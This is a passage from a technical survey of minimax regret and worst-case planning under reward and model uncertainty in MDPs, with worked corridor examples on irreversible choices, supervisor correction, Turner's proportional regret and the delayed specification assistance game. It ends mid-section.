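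The original paper also claimed that n = 1 gives the exact answer when the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent. This is wrong, and Rigter and colleagues attached a corrigendum to the version they posted in 2023. According to the corrigendum in Rigter's thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the method is only approximate here too, but the other results and the experiments stand. The likely reason is that the recursion adds the optimal cost from the next state in one step's gap and subtracts it in the following one, and the two terms cancel only if both steps use the same model.

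### What is hard about the problem

Xu and Mannor proved that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their result concerns sets of candidate rewards that are described by linear inequalities and may have exponentially many corners. It holds even though the transitions are known and the agent may randomise.

Minimax regret is much easier to compute for a short list of candidates. The agent can solve the ordinary MDP for each candidate to find the best attainable value, then solve one linear programme with one constraint per candidate, so three for r1, r2 and r3. The hardness therefore comes from searching a large candidate set for the worst reward. Maximin avoids this hardness, and Huang and colleagues could solve their maximin problem in polynomial time even with exponentially many corners.

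### Policies that are best for some candidate

One way to search is to list every policy the adversary might need. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, call a policy non-dominated if it is better than all others for at least one candidate reward. The adversary always has a best reply among these policies, and the agent can build its mixture from them. In the corridor with r1 and r2, the non-dominated policies are "enter A" and "enter B". Xu and Mannor gave a linear programme that finds the best mixture once the list is complete.

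The list can be very long, since there are up to |A|^|S| deterministic policies for |A| actions and |S| states. Regan and Boutilier's later algorithm, πWitness, builds the list by changing one action of a known policy and searching for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. Each search compares the changed policy with the whole list, so searches slow down as the list grows.

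Oh and Kim use the geometry of the set of candidate rewards instead. Each non-dominated policy is optimal throughout a region with flat boundaries, and these regions together fill the set. For example, when A is worth between 0 and 2 and B between 0 and 10, there are two regions, separated by the line on which both rooms are worth the same. The algorithm starts at any candidate reward, finds the optimal policy there and calculates the boundaries of its region. It then crosses each boundary, solves the MDP for a reward on the other side and repeats until it finds no new policies. The work per policy does not depend on how many policies it has already found, so the total time grows linearly with the number of non-dominated policies.

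They also tested a faster, approximate version that follows random straight lines through the candidate set and collects the policies it finds along them. They compared it with πWitness, stopped early, on random problems with five actions. The times below are how long it took to bring the error in minimax regret below 5%.

| States | Dimensions of the candidate set | Non-dominated policies (mean) | Approximate traversal | πWitness |
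|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 3.3 s | 109 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 22 s | 357 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 26 s | 243 s |

On the three larger sizes, πWitness did not get the error below 1% within 20 minutes, whereas the traversal method took at most 33 seconds. But the candidate sets had only two to four dimensions, so a few numbers determined the whole reward function. If the reward for every state and action were a separate unknown, the list could be far longer, and even linear time might be too slow.

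### Randomised and deterministic policies

The best deterministic policy in the corridor is "enter B", with a maximum regret of 1. Randomising reduces this only to 10/11 because the prizes are so unequal. If both rooms paid 10 under their respective candidates, always entering the same room would have a maximum regret of 10, and choosing by a fair coin flip would reduce it to 5. As in the maximin game, randomising helps because the adversary cannot foresee the coin flip, but an agent that enters the wrong room still loses the full amount.

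One practical reason to avoid randomising is that deterministic policies are easier for users to interpret, since they give a single choice in each state (Alizadeh, Traversi and Osmani, 2021). Alizadeh and colleagues also show that computing the best randomised policy and always taking its most likely action can produce a policy that is far from the best deterministic one.

This can happen at the junctions if each left turn now gives a reward of 1.2 under rL and each right turn gives 1 under rR. Turning left with probability 6/11 at both junctions is then optimal, with a maximum regret of 12/11, or about 1.09. The most likely action is "left" at both junctions, but an agent that always turns left has a regret of 2 if rR is true. Turning left once and right once has a lower maximum regret of 1.2.

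Finding the best deterministic policy can be hard even with two candidate reward functions. For example, on a long path of junctions, the turn at junction i might pay wᵢ for going left under rL and wᵢ for going right under rR. A deterministic policy splits the numbers w₁, w₂, … into two groups, and its maximum regret is the larger group's total. Minimising that regret means splitting the numbers as evenly as possible, which is a standard NP-hard problem. An agent that may randomise can flip a coin at every junction, which splits the total evenly in expectation.

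Alizadeh and colleagues solve the deterministic problem exactly by branch and bound. This method divides the policies into groups, calculates a lower bound on the regret in each group, and discards any group that cannot contain a better policy than the best one found so far. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, by Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, had already extended minimax regret beyond uncertain rewards. Their mixed-integer programme finds the best deterministic policy for a finite sample of models, and Rigter and colleagues used it for comparison in their tests.

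### Preparing a small set of policies

All these methods commit the agent to a single policy, whichever candidate is true. In some applications, people learn the true model shortly before they act, but must train for or approve each policy well in advance. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, give the example of a rescue team that prepares for several possible layouts of a disaster area. They look for the set of k deterministic policies that minimises the largest regret when the team can pick the most suitable policy after learning the layout.

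With k = 1, this is the ordinary deterministic problem, and the best choice in the corridor is "enter B", with a maximum regret of 1. With k = 2, the agent prepares both "enter A" and "enter B", and its maximum regret is 0. Each policy may depend only on the current state. If a policy could also depend on past observations, the agent might use them to infer the true model, and one policy could then behave like several.

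Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. They turn a logical formula into a set of models that differ in their transitions, with one model for each clause. The states correspond to the formula's variables, and the action in each state sets that variable to true or false. The agent reaches the reward in a given model only if its choices satisfy the corresponding clause, so a policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

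The KAPS algorithm uses two nested branch-and-bound searches. The outer search divides the models into k groups, and the inner search finds the best shared policy for each group. KAPS computes a lower bound on the regret of a partly specified policy by completing it optimally for each model separately, since the resulting regret never exceeds that of a shared completion. Given enough time, KAPS always returns an optimal set of policies.

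Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with earlier methods for k = 1 on 13 test problems, with a limit of five minutes each. KAPS found the lowest regret, or tied for it, on 11 problems and was within 0.01 of it on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer programme. On a taxi problem with 501 states, its regret was 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the next best method.

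The maintenance problems are the most similar to the corridor, because only the costs of labour and materials are uncertain. In all three, solving each model separately and keeping the solution with the lowest maximum regret gave a policy as good as the one from KAPS. KAPS also proved that no better policy existed, which took nine seconds for the largest version, with 501 states. After five minutes, the mixed-integer programme was still far from proving this.

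Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret on every benchmark. It removed all regret in a power-management problem and in a small grid world with holes in unknown places. This gain depends on the agent learning the true model before the first step. If it never learns whether r1 or r2 is the true reward, it cannot tell which of the two policies to use.

### Permitting several actions within a loss limit

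Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, limit regret instead of minimising it. They give a decision maker, such as a doctor, a menu of permitted actions in each state. They aim to permit as many actions as possible while keeping regret below a fixed limit under every model, whichever permitted actions the person chooses. Small losses can add up over repeated choices, so the limit applies to the total loss.

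For a menu policy Π, the loss from state s is

L(s) = max over models M of [best value under M − lowest value under M of any policy that follows the menus].

The limit must hold from every starting state. If the corridor's menu contains only door B, the maximum loss across r1 and r2 is 1. If it contains both doors, the maximum loss is 10, because the person might enter A when r2 is true. With a limit of 0.95, no menu is acceptable, although the randomised minimax regret policy has a maximum regret of 0.91. The guarantee must hold for every possible choice from the menus, even if the person doesn't mix the doors in the right proportions.

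Song and Marrero give an exact test for whether a menu policy breaks the limit when each reward and transition probability has its own range. The test checks whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution, which would be a model in which the policy breaks the limit. Finding such a model is NP-hard even if the rewards are known and each menu contains a single action. For larger problems, they therefore use upper bounds on the loss, which they call certificates. Their algorithm starts from a policy that passes, tries adding one action at a time, and keeps an addition only if the bound stays within the limit.

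The simplest bound subtracts the lowest value that the menus allow under any model from the highest best value under any model. It never understates the loss but can greatly overstate it, because the two values may come from different models. For the menu with only door B, it subtracts B's value of 0 under r1 from the best value of 10 under r2, giving 10, but the true loss is 1. Song and Marrero's tighter bounds keep more of the comparison within a single model. In 30 small test cases, the simple bound led to the largest possible menus in 26 and certified nothing in the other four. An exhaustive search with a tighter bound found the largest menus in all 30.

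Song and Marrero's main application is the treatment of high blood pressure, with ten yearly decisions and up to 196 drug combinations. The uncertainty is in each patient's future blood pressure and cholesterol, which affect the transitions. They set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health. They used survey data representing 32.0 million American adults for whom the model allowed a choice of treatments at some point. For 93.6% of these adults, the algorithm certified a plan with real alternatives. For 3.4%, it proved that no plan could meet the limit, and 2.2% of cases remained unresolved.

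When Song and Marrero built the menus from the central forecast alone, only 0.2% of adults had a plan that stayed within the limit under all the forecasts. Among the plans that failed, the median worst loss was about 0.30 quality-adjusted life-years, ten times the limit. Within the certified menus, always choosing the fewest current medications lost an average of 0.003 quality-adjusted life-years, or about one day, under the central forecast. All these figures are predictions of the disease model, and Song and Marrero have not yet tested the menus with doctors and patients. The guarantee depends on how widely the forecasts range. In a panel of 244 patients, the algorithm certified alternatives for at least 234 with the standard ranges, but for only 155 when the ranges were twice as wide.

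## How irreversible choices raise worst-case regret

In the corridor, the lowest possible maximum regret under r1 and r2 is 10/11. Replacing the one-way doors with ordinary ones would not lower it if the agent never learned the true reward. The agent could then divide its time between the rooms instead of committing to one, but the best division is still 1/11 in A and 10/11 in B, with the same average loss. If the agent learns the true reward after it has started to act, ordinary doors let it move to the better room and reduce its long-run regret to zero, while one-way doors may leave it stuck in the worse room.

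### Mistakes that the agent can undo

By Turner's argument above, the best long-run average reward in a communicating MDP is the same from every state, because the agent can keep trying to reach a better state until it succeeds. If the MDP has n states and each attempt of n steps succeeds with probability at least p, the agent reaches the better state in at most n/p steps on average. With five states and p = 0.1, this is 50 steps.

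The trip does reduce total reward. Bartlett and Tewari prove that, if rewards are never negative, starting in s instead of s′ reduces total reward by at most the best average reward per step times the expected travel time from s to s′. In the building with ordinary doors, an agent that starts in A when r2 is true needs two steps to reach B, where it would have earned 10 per step. The bound is 10 × 2 = 20, which is exactly what the agent loses. Over a million steps, this loss averages 0.00002 per step.

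Now suppose a supervisor tells the agent the true reward after t steps. Under r2, the agent has missed at most 10t by then, and it loses at most another 20 on the trip to B. Both amounts are fixed, so the long-run regret is zero. Turner concludes more generally that, in a communicating MDP, if the supervisor can install the best policy after any finite delay, the agent has no long-run regret under any reward function, whatever it did before. The result extends to weakly communicating MDPs, such as the building with the slide, because the agent leaves the slide for good under every policy.

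### The cost of a detour under discounting

An agent that discounts future rewards does lose something by arriving late. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give a limit on this loss. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent can get from s to s′, and from s′ to s, with certainty in at most k steps. The best discounted values from the two states then differ by at most

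(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

To see why, let V be the best value from s′. An agent in s can reach s′ in k steps, earning at least 0 on the way, and then collect V, discounted by γᵏ. The best value from s is therefore at least γᵏV, so the gap between the two values is at most (1 − γᵏ)V. Since no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the gap is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which equals 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹, the discounted value of k steps at full reward.

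With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If two states are three steps apart, their best values differ by at most 2.97. At 100 steps apart, the limit is 63.4, and at 300 steps it is 95.1. So for an agent that discounts, a very long way back can be almost as bad as no way back. If the agent cannot get back, the difference can be the full 100. This happens in the corridor when A gives a reward of 1 per step and B gives 0, because the best value is then 100 from A and 0 from B.

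Turner and colleagues studied side effects, the damage an agent does while carrying out a badly specified task. If the agent can always return quickly to its starting state, it can reduce the best attainable value of the true reward by only a limited amount, even though nobody has specified that reward. But they point out that irreversible dynamics often prevent an agent from keeping its starting state reachable.

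### Heaven or hell

The standard example of an irreversible mistake has two possible worlds. In the first, action α leads to hell, where the reward is 0 forever, and action β leads to heaven, where it is 1 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in and cannot find out before its first action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, credits the example to Marcus Hutter.

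After m steps, the policies have these regrets:

| First action | Regret in the first world | Regret in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| α | m | 0 |
| β | 0 | m |
| α with probability q, otherwise β | qm | (1 − q)m |

The regret in at least one world therefore grows in proportion to time. Flipping a fair coin limits it to m/2 in each world, and no policy has a lower maximum. Wang and Si (2026) prove this in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* for a version with one starting state and two states that the agent can never leave. Every policy there has regret of at least 1/2 per step in one of the two worlds. Using the whole history of states and actions does not help, because the agent visits the starting state only once.

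These regrets are totals over time, so dividing them by the number of steps gives the long-run regret used in the corridor. Long-run regret is positive if the total grows in proportion to time and zero if it grows more slowly ("sublinear" regret).

The agent in Leike's example doesn't know which action leads to the good place, while the agent in the corridor knows where each door leads but not which room is good. The calculation is the same in both cases. If one candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 per step only in A and another gives 1 per step only in B, the corridor produces the same regrets as in the table above.

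Whether the agent can escape the problem depends on both the doors and the timing of the information. For r1 and r2, the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve in the long run is:

| | Never learns the reward | Observes rewards as it acts | Told the reward after some steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary doors | 10/11 | 0 | 0 |
| One-way doors, may wait | 10/11 | 10/11 | 0 |
| One-way doors, must enter at once | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |

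With ordinary doors, an agent that observes rewards can enter A, stay if the reward is 1, and otherwise move to B. With one-way doors, it has to stay in whichever one it enters first. Waiting in the corridor doesn't help an agent that relies on its own observations, because the reward there is 0 under both candidate reward functions. Waiting does help an agent that expects to be told which candidate is correct, since the delay doesn't reduce its long-run reward.

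Suppose the agent must enter a room by a deadline, and a supervisor arrives in time with probability c, whichever reward is true. The agent needs to gamble only if the supervisor doesn't arrive, so the lowest maximum regret falls from 10/11 to (1 − c) × 10/11. With c = 0.9, this is about 0.09.

### What learning theory assumes instead

Since no learner can guarantee low regret in both of Leike's worlds, theorists make assumptions that rule such cases out. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) group these assumptions in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The most common is that the agent can recover from any error, either because something periodically returns it to the start or because the MDP is communicating. Other work gives the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, such as a policy already known to be safe. A less common approach lets the agent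 ask for help.

Some papers avoid the problem by measuring regret only against what the agent could still achieve from the states it has reached. An agent in hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally good. In the corridor example, an agent that entered A when r2 was true would have zero regret measured from A, but 10 per step measured from the corridor. The first figure is useful for choosing actions in A, but not for judging whether the agent should have entered it.

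Leike states the assumption of recovery more precisely by comparing two agents. One follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one, while the other follows the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the gap between the values they can expect from the switch onward tends to zero as the switch comes later. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses the same condition.

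Leike allows discount functions under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. A detour of fixed length then takes up a shrinking share of the future the agent cares about, so later mistakes are easier to repair, and weakly communicating environments with finitely many states are recoverable. Under ordinary discounting by γᵗ, these environments may not be recoverable, because a detour of k steps can reduce the value by up to a fraction 1 − γᵏ, however late it happens.

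Leike proves that a learner in a recoverable environment has sublinear regret if its expected value approaches the best attainable value and the discount function meets mild conditions. One such learner uses Thompson sampling. It draws a model at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that model for a while, and then draws again.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows everything can have linear regret if it plans with discounted rewards but its regret is measured without discounting. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 per step immediately, while B gives 10 per step but only after 30 steps with no reward. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 9 to the agent and B about 3.8, so it enters A and cannot leave. After the first 30 steps, it misses 9 per step forever. The agent's discounting causes this loss, so more information would not prevent it.

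#### Weak communication and unreachable states

For long-run averages, the usual assumption is weak communication. Bartlett and Tewari adopt it as the most general of the four standard MDP classes they consider. If their algorithm is given an upper bound H on how much the starting state can affect total reward, its regret after T steps grows roughly as H·S·√(AT), for S states and A actions. Regret per step therefore falls roughly as 1/√T. They also proposed a version that does not need H, but Fruit and colleagues later reported a major flaw in its proof.

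Fruit and colleagues addressed the separate problem of learners that keep searching for unreachable states such as room U. Their algorithm, TUCRL, at first treats an unvisited state as possibly reachable. Once it has tried an action more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t without reaching the state, it assumes that the action does not lead there. The threshold rises with time, so TUCRL occasionally treats an action it had ruled out as a possible route again.

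On a taxi problem with 500 states, 100 of them unreachable, the regret of UCRL, a standard optimistic learner, grew linearly, while TUCRL learned successfully. Without the unreachable states, the two performed similarly.

The title of their paper refers to non-communicating MDPs, but the result requires the agent to start in a set of states that can all reach one another and that it cannot leave. The result therefore does not cover an agent that starts in the corridor with one-way doors, because it cannot get back there from A or B. An agent that starts inside room A does meet the condition, and can learn that the other rooms are out of reach.

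Uncertainty about which states are reachable can increase regret even without traps. In another of their examples, one action gives an average reward of 1/2 per step, while a second may lead, with an unknown probability ε at each attempt, to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The second action is the best long-run choice if ε is positive, even if tiny, but a waste of time if ε is zero. Fruit and colleagues prove that a learner that reliably finds the better state in a reasonable time whenever it is reachable must also keep trying when it is not. In that case, its regret grows faster than any fixed power of the logarithm of time, although it can still be sublinear.

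The more recent *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* keeps the same restriction while studying agents that must also satisfy limits on long-run costs. Its central proof needs a stationary policy that settles into a single region, whatever the starting state. Such a policy may not exist in a multichain MDP, a case the paper describes as more challenging and leaves open.

#### When learning removes the conflict between the criteria

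Wang and Si study worst-case planning under weak communication, for an agent that knows the reward but not the transitions. An adversary picks one transition model from a set and keeps it, while the agent can use everything it has observed. Wang and Si prove that a policy with sublinear regret under every model also has the highest guaranteed long-run average reward. This guaranteed average equals the lowest of the models' best attainable averages, so the agent loses no long-run average reward by not knowing the model. The same policy therefore solves both the maximin and the minimax regret problems.

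Such a policy exists when all the models are weakly communicating. Wang and Si build it by running existing learning algorithms over longer and longer periods, restarting them each time. The heaven-or-hell example shows that some condition is necessary. The best attainable average reward is 1 in both worlds, but no policy can guarantee more than 1/2.

The result is similar in the building with ordinary doors if the agent observes rewards. It checks A first and moves to B if A gives no reward, so it receives 1 per step under r1 and 10 under r2. Its guaranteed value rises from 10/11 to 1, and its maximum regret falls from 10/11 to 0. The maximin and minimax regret agents, which made almost opposite choices in the corridor, can follow the same policy here.

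A policy with zero long-run regret can still lose a lot early on. Wang and Si show that policies with the best long-run average may perform arbitrarily badly in finite time, and that constant exploration lets the total shortfall grow without limit. They construct a policy that follows the best plan for the worst-case model while testing whether its observations fit that model. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the period. The policy's total shortfall relative to the guaranteed average stays bounded.

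#### Asking before entering

An agent that faces irreversible choices needs information before it acts. Plaut and colleagues let their agent consult a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, cannot return to the start at will, and may never see exactly the same state twice.

The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks a mentor for help in states that differ too much from those it already knows. This works only if advice for one state is a reasonable guide to similar states, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. They first prove that the agent avoids irreparable errors, and then that an algorithm that guarantees this in general must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent's regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so it eventually acts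 almost entirely on its own.

The result is limited because it measures regret relative to the mentor. If the mentor would enter A when r2 is true, the agent can do the same and have no regret. Plaut and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but that result assumes a finite state space.

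Second, the bound on regret per step can shrink extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). The exponent is 3/4 when n = 1 and 21/22 when n = 10. With n = 10, reducing the bound on regret per step by a factor of ten would take about 10²² times as many steps.

### Turner's objection to the worst case

In Appendix F.10 of the thesis, Turner asks whether later correction makes low worst-case regret a reasonable goal. The appendix measures loss by proportional regret, which for a given reward function is

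(best attainable value − value of the policy) / (best attainable value − lowest attainable value).

Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. It is defined as 0 when the highest and lowest values are equal.

Suppose the designers express their uncertainty about the reward as a probability distribution D over the candidate rewards. A policy is robust in Turner's sense if its expected proportional regret is low, whatever D is. Turner proves that this is the same as having low proportional regret under every candidate. Expected regret is an average over the candidates, so it can't exceed the largest regret under any of them, and it equals that largest regret when D puts all its probability on the worst candidate.

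An agent that never learns anything about which reward function in a very broad candidate set is the true one has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half. Turner points out that this limit need not apply if a supervisor can later replace the agent's policy with the best one for the true reward.

#### When correction works

Suppose the supervisor steps in after t steps, and the agent is then certain to be somewhere from which it can return to its starting state in k steps. Turner proves that its proportional regret is at most

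1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ

for every reward function. The idea is the same as for the detour. In the worst case, the agent wastes t steps, spends k steps going back, and then behaves optimally. With γ = 0.99, an agent that waits in the corridor for ten steps has a proportional regret of at most 0.096. An agent that wanders through the building with ordinary doors for ten steps, and is then one step from the corridor, has a limit of 0.105. Both limits tend to zero as γ approaches 1.

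In a three-state example, Turner shows that the bound can be exact. The agent starts in a state with reward 0, next to one with reward 0.5 and one with reward 1. It moves to the state with reward 0.5, and the supervisor corrects it one step later. The agent then has to go back through the start to reach the best state. Its proportional regret is 1 − γ², or about 0.02 for γ = 0.99.

This result already covers some non-communicating MDPs, including the corridor with one-way doors if the agent waits there.

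#### The counterexample

The guarantee fails when the agent must make an irreversible choice before the supervisor can act. In Turner's counterexample, the agent starts in state s1 and must move to s2 or s3. One candidate reward is higher in s2, and another is higher in s3. Whichever state the agent chooses, the supervisor may then announce that the other was the right choice. The supervisor can change the agent's policy but cannot return the agent to s1.

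The corridor gives the same result if we remove the option to wait. The agent's proportional regret is 1 under r2 if it enters A, and 1 under r1 if it enters B. Turner concludes that no policy avoids the maximum proportional regret, for any delay t above zero and any positive discount factor.

This conclusion is correct for deterministic policies. An agent that enters A with probability p has a proportional regret of 1 − p under r1 and p under r2, so a fair coin flip reduces the maximum to 1/2. Randomising therefore weakens the counterexample but does not remove it.

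Turner also remarks that going right intuitively destroys fewer options, although the worst case doesn't reflect this. For example, suppose door B in the corridor leads to three rooms connected by ordinary doors, while door A still leads to a single room. There are four candidate rewards, each giving 1 per step in exactly one of the four rooms. The agent must go through a door at once, before the supervisor announces the true reward.

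| Choice | Candidates with no regret | Highest proportional regret | Average over the four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A | 1 of 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Enter B | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Fair coin flip | none | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Entering B lets the supervisor satisfy three of the four candidate reward functions, but both doors have the same worst-case regret. The coin flip minimizes worst-case regret, and it would still do so if there were 99 rooms behind B, even though the average regret of entering B would then be only 1/100.

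Turner concludes from the counterexample that requiring robustness against every distribution is too restrictive in non-communicating environments, even with perfect correction. The thesis then replaces worst-case regret with criteria that average over rewards.

#### What the argument defeats

In the counterexample, an agent that must choose immediately cannot keep its regret low under every candidate reward function. For instance, no policy can keep worst-case proportional regret below 0.1. Neither a better algorithm nor a better supervisor who arrived after the choice would change this.

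Minimax regret is a weaker requirement, because it sets no upper limit on regret. With the original payoffs of r1 and r2, it still selects a policy, although the lowest achievable maximum regret is 10/11. This figure is high because of the agent's situation, so changing the criterion would not reduce it. Averaging over rewards, for example, might select a different door, but the maximum regret of that choice would still be at least 10/11.

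The objection applies to a non-communicating environment only when the candidate reward functions favour different irreversible moves, the agent must choose by some deadline, and no decisive information arrives before then. If the agent can keep waiting, or if the supervisor always arrives before the deadline, the long-run worst-case regret is zero even though some moves are irreversible.

The version with three rooms behind B raises a stronger objection. Minimax regret does give an answer there, which is to flip a coin, but it ignores how many candidates each door can still satisfy. If the designers think the four candidates are equally likely, flipping a coin doubles their expected regret compared with entering B. In that case they have good reason to reject minimax regret, because it doesn't use what they know about how likely each candidate is.

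Without such probabilities, the case is less clear. Dividing one wing of a building into more rooms, and adding a candidate reward for each, does not by itself make room A less likely to be the right one. A defender of minimax regret can therefore count it as an advantage that the rule does not depend on the number of candidates, since that number may depend only on how finely somebody described the options.

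The objection is also stronger when the agent cannot randomise, because both doors then have a maximum proportional regret of 1 and the criterion does not favour either. This tie comes partly from dividing each regret by the amount at stake. With the original payoffs, ordinary regret is at most 10 for entering A and at most 1 for entering B, so a deterministic agent enters B.

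## Averages and proportional regret in place of the worst case

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* drops worst-case regret and instead uses averages over a probability distribution D of reward functions. Unlike a requirement of low regret for every D, an average can favour an irreversible step that would be a mistake under some reward functions, as long as those functions are unlikely or the loss under them is small.

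### Expected regret under a prior

The simplest criterion of this kind picks the policy with the lowest expected regret,

E[max V(π′, r)] − E[V(π, r)],

where both expectations are over reward functions drawn from D. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this quantity the Bayes regret. As before, minimising it amounts to maximising expected value. If the agent never learns anything about the reward, a policy's expected value is simply its value under the average reward function r̄, because value is linear in the reward. The agent can solve one ordinary MDP with r̄ as its reward, and it never needs to randomise.

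In the corridor, let q be the probability of r1 and 1 − q the probability of r2. On average, room A pays q per step and room B pays 10(1 − q). Entering A is right only if

q > 10(1 − q), which gives q > 10/11.

If the two candidates are equally likely, the agent enters B and has an expected regret of 0.5. The minimax regret policy has a regret of 0.91 under both candidates, so its expected regret is 0.91 whatever q is.

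Giving r3 some probability lowers the probabilities of r1 and r2, but the choice of door depends only on the ratio between those two. Entering A is right if r1 is more than ten times as likely as r2. A candidate that gives a reward of 0.001 in A and a huge one in U adds at most 0.001 to the average reward in A, so it can change the choice only when the average rewards of the two doors are almost equal.

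The lowest expected regret that any policy can achieve is the smaller of q, from entering B, and 10(1 − q), from entering A. This is highest at q = 10/11, where it equals the minimax regret, which is also 10/11. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) proves that, for decisions based on noisy estimates, the minimax regret likewise equals the lowest expected regret under the least favourable prior.

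### Proportional regret

Expected regret gives more weight to candidate reward functions with larger rewards. In the corridor, r2 counts for ten times as much as r1 because its reward is 10. If two designers wrote the reward functions on unrelated scales, that factor of ten is arbitrary. Turner's proportional regret removes the factor by dividing each regret by the gap between the best and worst attainable values.

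Multiplying a reward function by a positive number m and adding a constant b to every reward does not change a policy's proportional regret. Every value is multiplied by m and shifted by the same amount, so the shift cancels in each difference and m cancels in the ratio. As a result, entering A has an expected proportional regret of 1 − q and entering B has one of q, so A is the better choice when q exceeds 1/2, compared with 10/11 for ordinary regret. Which threshold is right depends on whether the designers meant r2's prize to be ten times as valuable as r1's.

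Reversing the sign of a reward function turns its best policies into its worst. Turner shows that a policy with proportional regret x under r therefore has proportional regret 1 − x under −r, provided that policies do not all have the same value under r. Either x or 1 − x is at least 1/2, which proves what the thesis calls a no-free-lunch theorem: if the candidate set contains both r and some −mr + b, every policy that learns nothing about the reward has a worst-case proportional regret of at least 1/2.

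Many candidate sets meet this condition. If the reward in each state can lie anywhere between a and b, the set contains the mirror image a + b − r of every candidate r. The corridor also meets it if the agent must enter a room, because r2 = 10 − 10r1 in both rooms. No policy can therefore beat the fair coin flip there.

The same symmetry limits what averaging can achieve. Suppose D draws the reward of each state independently and uniformly between a and b. Each reward function is then as likely as its mirror image, so a policy's average proportional regret equals 1 minus itself and must be 1/2. This holds for every policy if the agent's choices matter at all and it never learns anything about the reward. Averaging can distinguish between policies only if D favours some outcomes over others, or if the agent will learn more about the reward later. Turner's point about keeping options open relies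 on the agent or its supervisor learning more.

### Acting before the reward is known

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) define this precisely as the delayed specification assistance game, which also forms a chapter of Turner's thesis.

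The game has two players, a person and an assistant. Both see the state of the world, but only the person knows the true reward function. The person states it completely at a random time t, and the assistant learns nothing about it before then. Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a customer, who can drive to a place close to many likely pick-ups. A restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders faces the same problem.

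Once the assistant knows the reward, it should simply follow the best policy for it. The open question is how to act before then. Let V*(s, r) be the best attainable discounted value from state s under r, and let V*(s) be its average over D. The assistant should maximise

E[ r̄(s₀) + γ r̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹ r̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ V*(sₜ) ],

where s₀, s₁, … are the states it passes through. To derive this, Turner and colleagues split each run at time t. Before t, the assistant's behaviour cannot depend on the true reward, so the average reward r̄ can stand in for it. After t, the assistant earns the best value still attainable from wherever it is. Turner's term for a rescaled version of V*(s), which leaves out the reward of the current state, is POWER.

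If r̄ is the same in every state, as in the symmetric case above, only the last term matters, and the assistant should only keep good options available. If POWER is the same in every state, options do not matter and the assistant should maximise r̄. In a communicating MDP, POWER becomes equal across states as γ tends to 1, because the agent can reach any state from any other.

#### How long to wait in the corridor

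Suppose r1 and r2 are equally likely and γ = 0.99. If the agent enters B at once, it expects 5 per step. If it first learns the true reward and then enters the right room, it expects

½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5 per step.

The second figure is the best attainable value under each candidate, weighted by its probability. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) measures regret against the same weighted sum. Waiting t steps for the answer multiplies the 5.5 by 0.99ᵗ, so waiting pays if

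0.99ᵗ × 5.5 > 5.

The left-hand side is 5.02 after 9 steps and 4.97 after 10, so the agent should wait if the answer comes within 9 steps and otherwise enter B immediately. With γ = 0.999 it should wait for up to 95 steps, and an agent that cares only about its long-run average should wait for any finite time.

How long it should wait also depends on the prior:

| Probability of r1 | Better door now | Value per step, entering now | Value per step, told first | Longest wait that pays |
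|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 9 | 9.1 | 1 step |
| 0.5 | B | 5 | 5.5 | 9 steps |
| 10/11 | either | 0.91 | 1.82 | 68 steps |
| 0.99 | A | 0.99 | 1.09 | 9 steps |

Relative to what the agent could get without it, the answer is most valuable when the two doors look equally good. With ordinary doors, the agent would have no reason to wait. It could enter B at once, collect whatever is there, and leave for A if r1 turned out to be true, arriving only one step later than from the corridor.

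An agent that plans with the average reward would never wait, because the corridor gives no reward. Such an agent treats its current beliefs as fixed, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as a common approximation to Bayes-optimal planning. A Bayes-optimal agent accounts for how its beliefs will change, so it can assign value to waiting.

#### When the time of the answer is unknown

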